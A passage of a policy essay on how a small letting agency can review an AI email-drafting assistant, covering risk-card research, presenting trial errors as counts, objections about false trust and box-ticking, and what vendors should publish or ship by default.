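| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who used the report, but the scores don't show that anyone detected a risk. The researchers gave high marks to emails that made a clear recommendation and backed it with varied arguments about the system's risks, data and benefits. The card sets out this information in short rows. The documents contained no planted faults or false statements, and writers could earn equal credit for approving or rejecting the system. The card also summarises existing work, and Bogucka and colleagues don't think it can replace a detailed report.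 One developer suspected that the card's simple picture might be missing something.

So the study supports a short format for telling people the result, but offers little evidence on how to find the risks. An interactive tool may work better than a document for finding them. CyberSmart reports that government research with 2,500 users of a free cybersecurity toolkit found that small, tailored actions prompted people to act more than static guidance did. Most respondents to the DSIT consultation also liked the idea of a decision tree that shows one step at a time.

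The agency's page could list the features left off, the vendor's written promises, the trial result and the two people who can disconnect the assistant. It should give the trial result as "3 wrong out of 30", since research cited by Bogucka and colleagues suggests that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better as counts than as percentages. The page also needs to list what nobody has checked, starting with whether an attack would work and whether the vendor's database is secure.

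### Objections

There is a serious risk that a review like this does more harm than no review, because a firm that has spent a day on it may trust the product more than it should. The proposed review reduces this risk by never treating a clean trial of 30 emails as enough to allow sending without approval. Staff may still approve drafts with less care because they know the manager has checked the product. A study cited by Bogucka and colleagues found that people trusted an AI model slightly less after reading a short description than after a longer one, so a brief document may not inflate trust by itself. That evidence is thin, and it isn't about reviews that people have done themselves. A proper test would have small firms review products with planted faults and record what they switched on afterwards.

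Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of their surgical checklist but saw little benefit, and a busy manager could copy last year's answers in ten minutes. The review makes copying harder by requiring evidence from outside the form, such as marked drafts, a screenshot of the settings or an email from the vendor. A colleague could also pick two of the seven steps at random and ask to see the evidence. This check would catch a single invented answer 29% of the time, and at least one of three invented answers 71% of the time. In a firm of twelve, though, the colleague may not want to ask. Reviewers are also more likely to do a task properly if it changes something, and steps 2, 5 and 6 can each lead to a change in settings.

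The remaining objection is that small firms shouldn't have to do this work, because vendors and model providers know the answers. This is largely right for data and model changes. If 400 letting agencies each spent an hour and three quarters on steps 3 and 4, they would spend 700 hours finding the same facts, which the vendor could publish once. The Federation of Small Businesses wants standardised model cards that tell firms how providers use their data and who is responsible when things go wrong. CyberSmart would have such cards cover retention, training, and changes to models and their abilities.

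But steps 3 and 4 take less than a quarter of the day. Only the agency knows that its mailbox contains medical letters, that its tenants write in Polish, or who is in the office on Fridays. It also has a duty to protect tenants' data, whatever the vendor publishes. Vendors could help most by shipping the assistant with automatic sending off and letting it open only the sender's own record, which would protect every customer, including those that never do a review. The letting agency can't insist on this, but a trade association that tests products for 400 agencies could require it before recommending a product.
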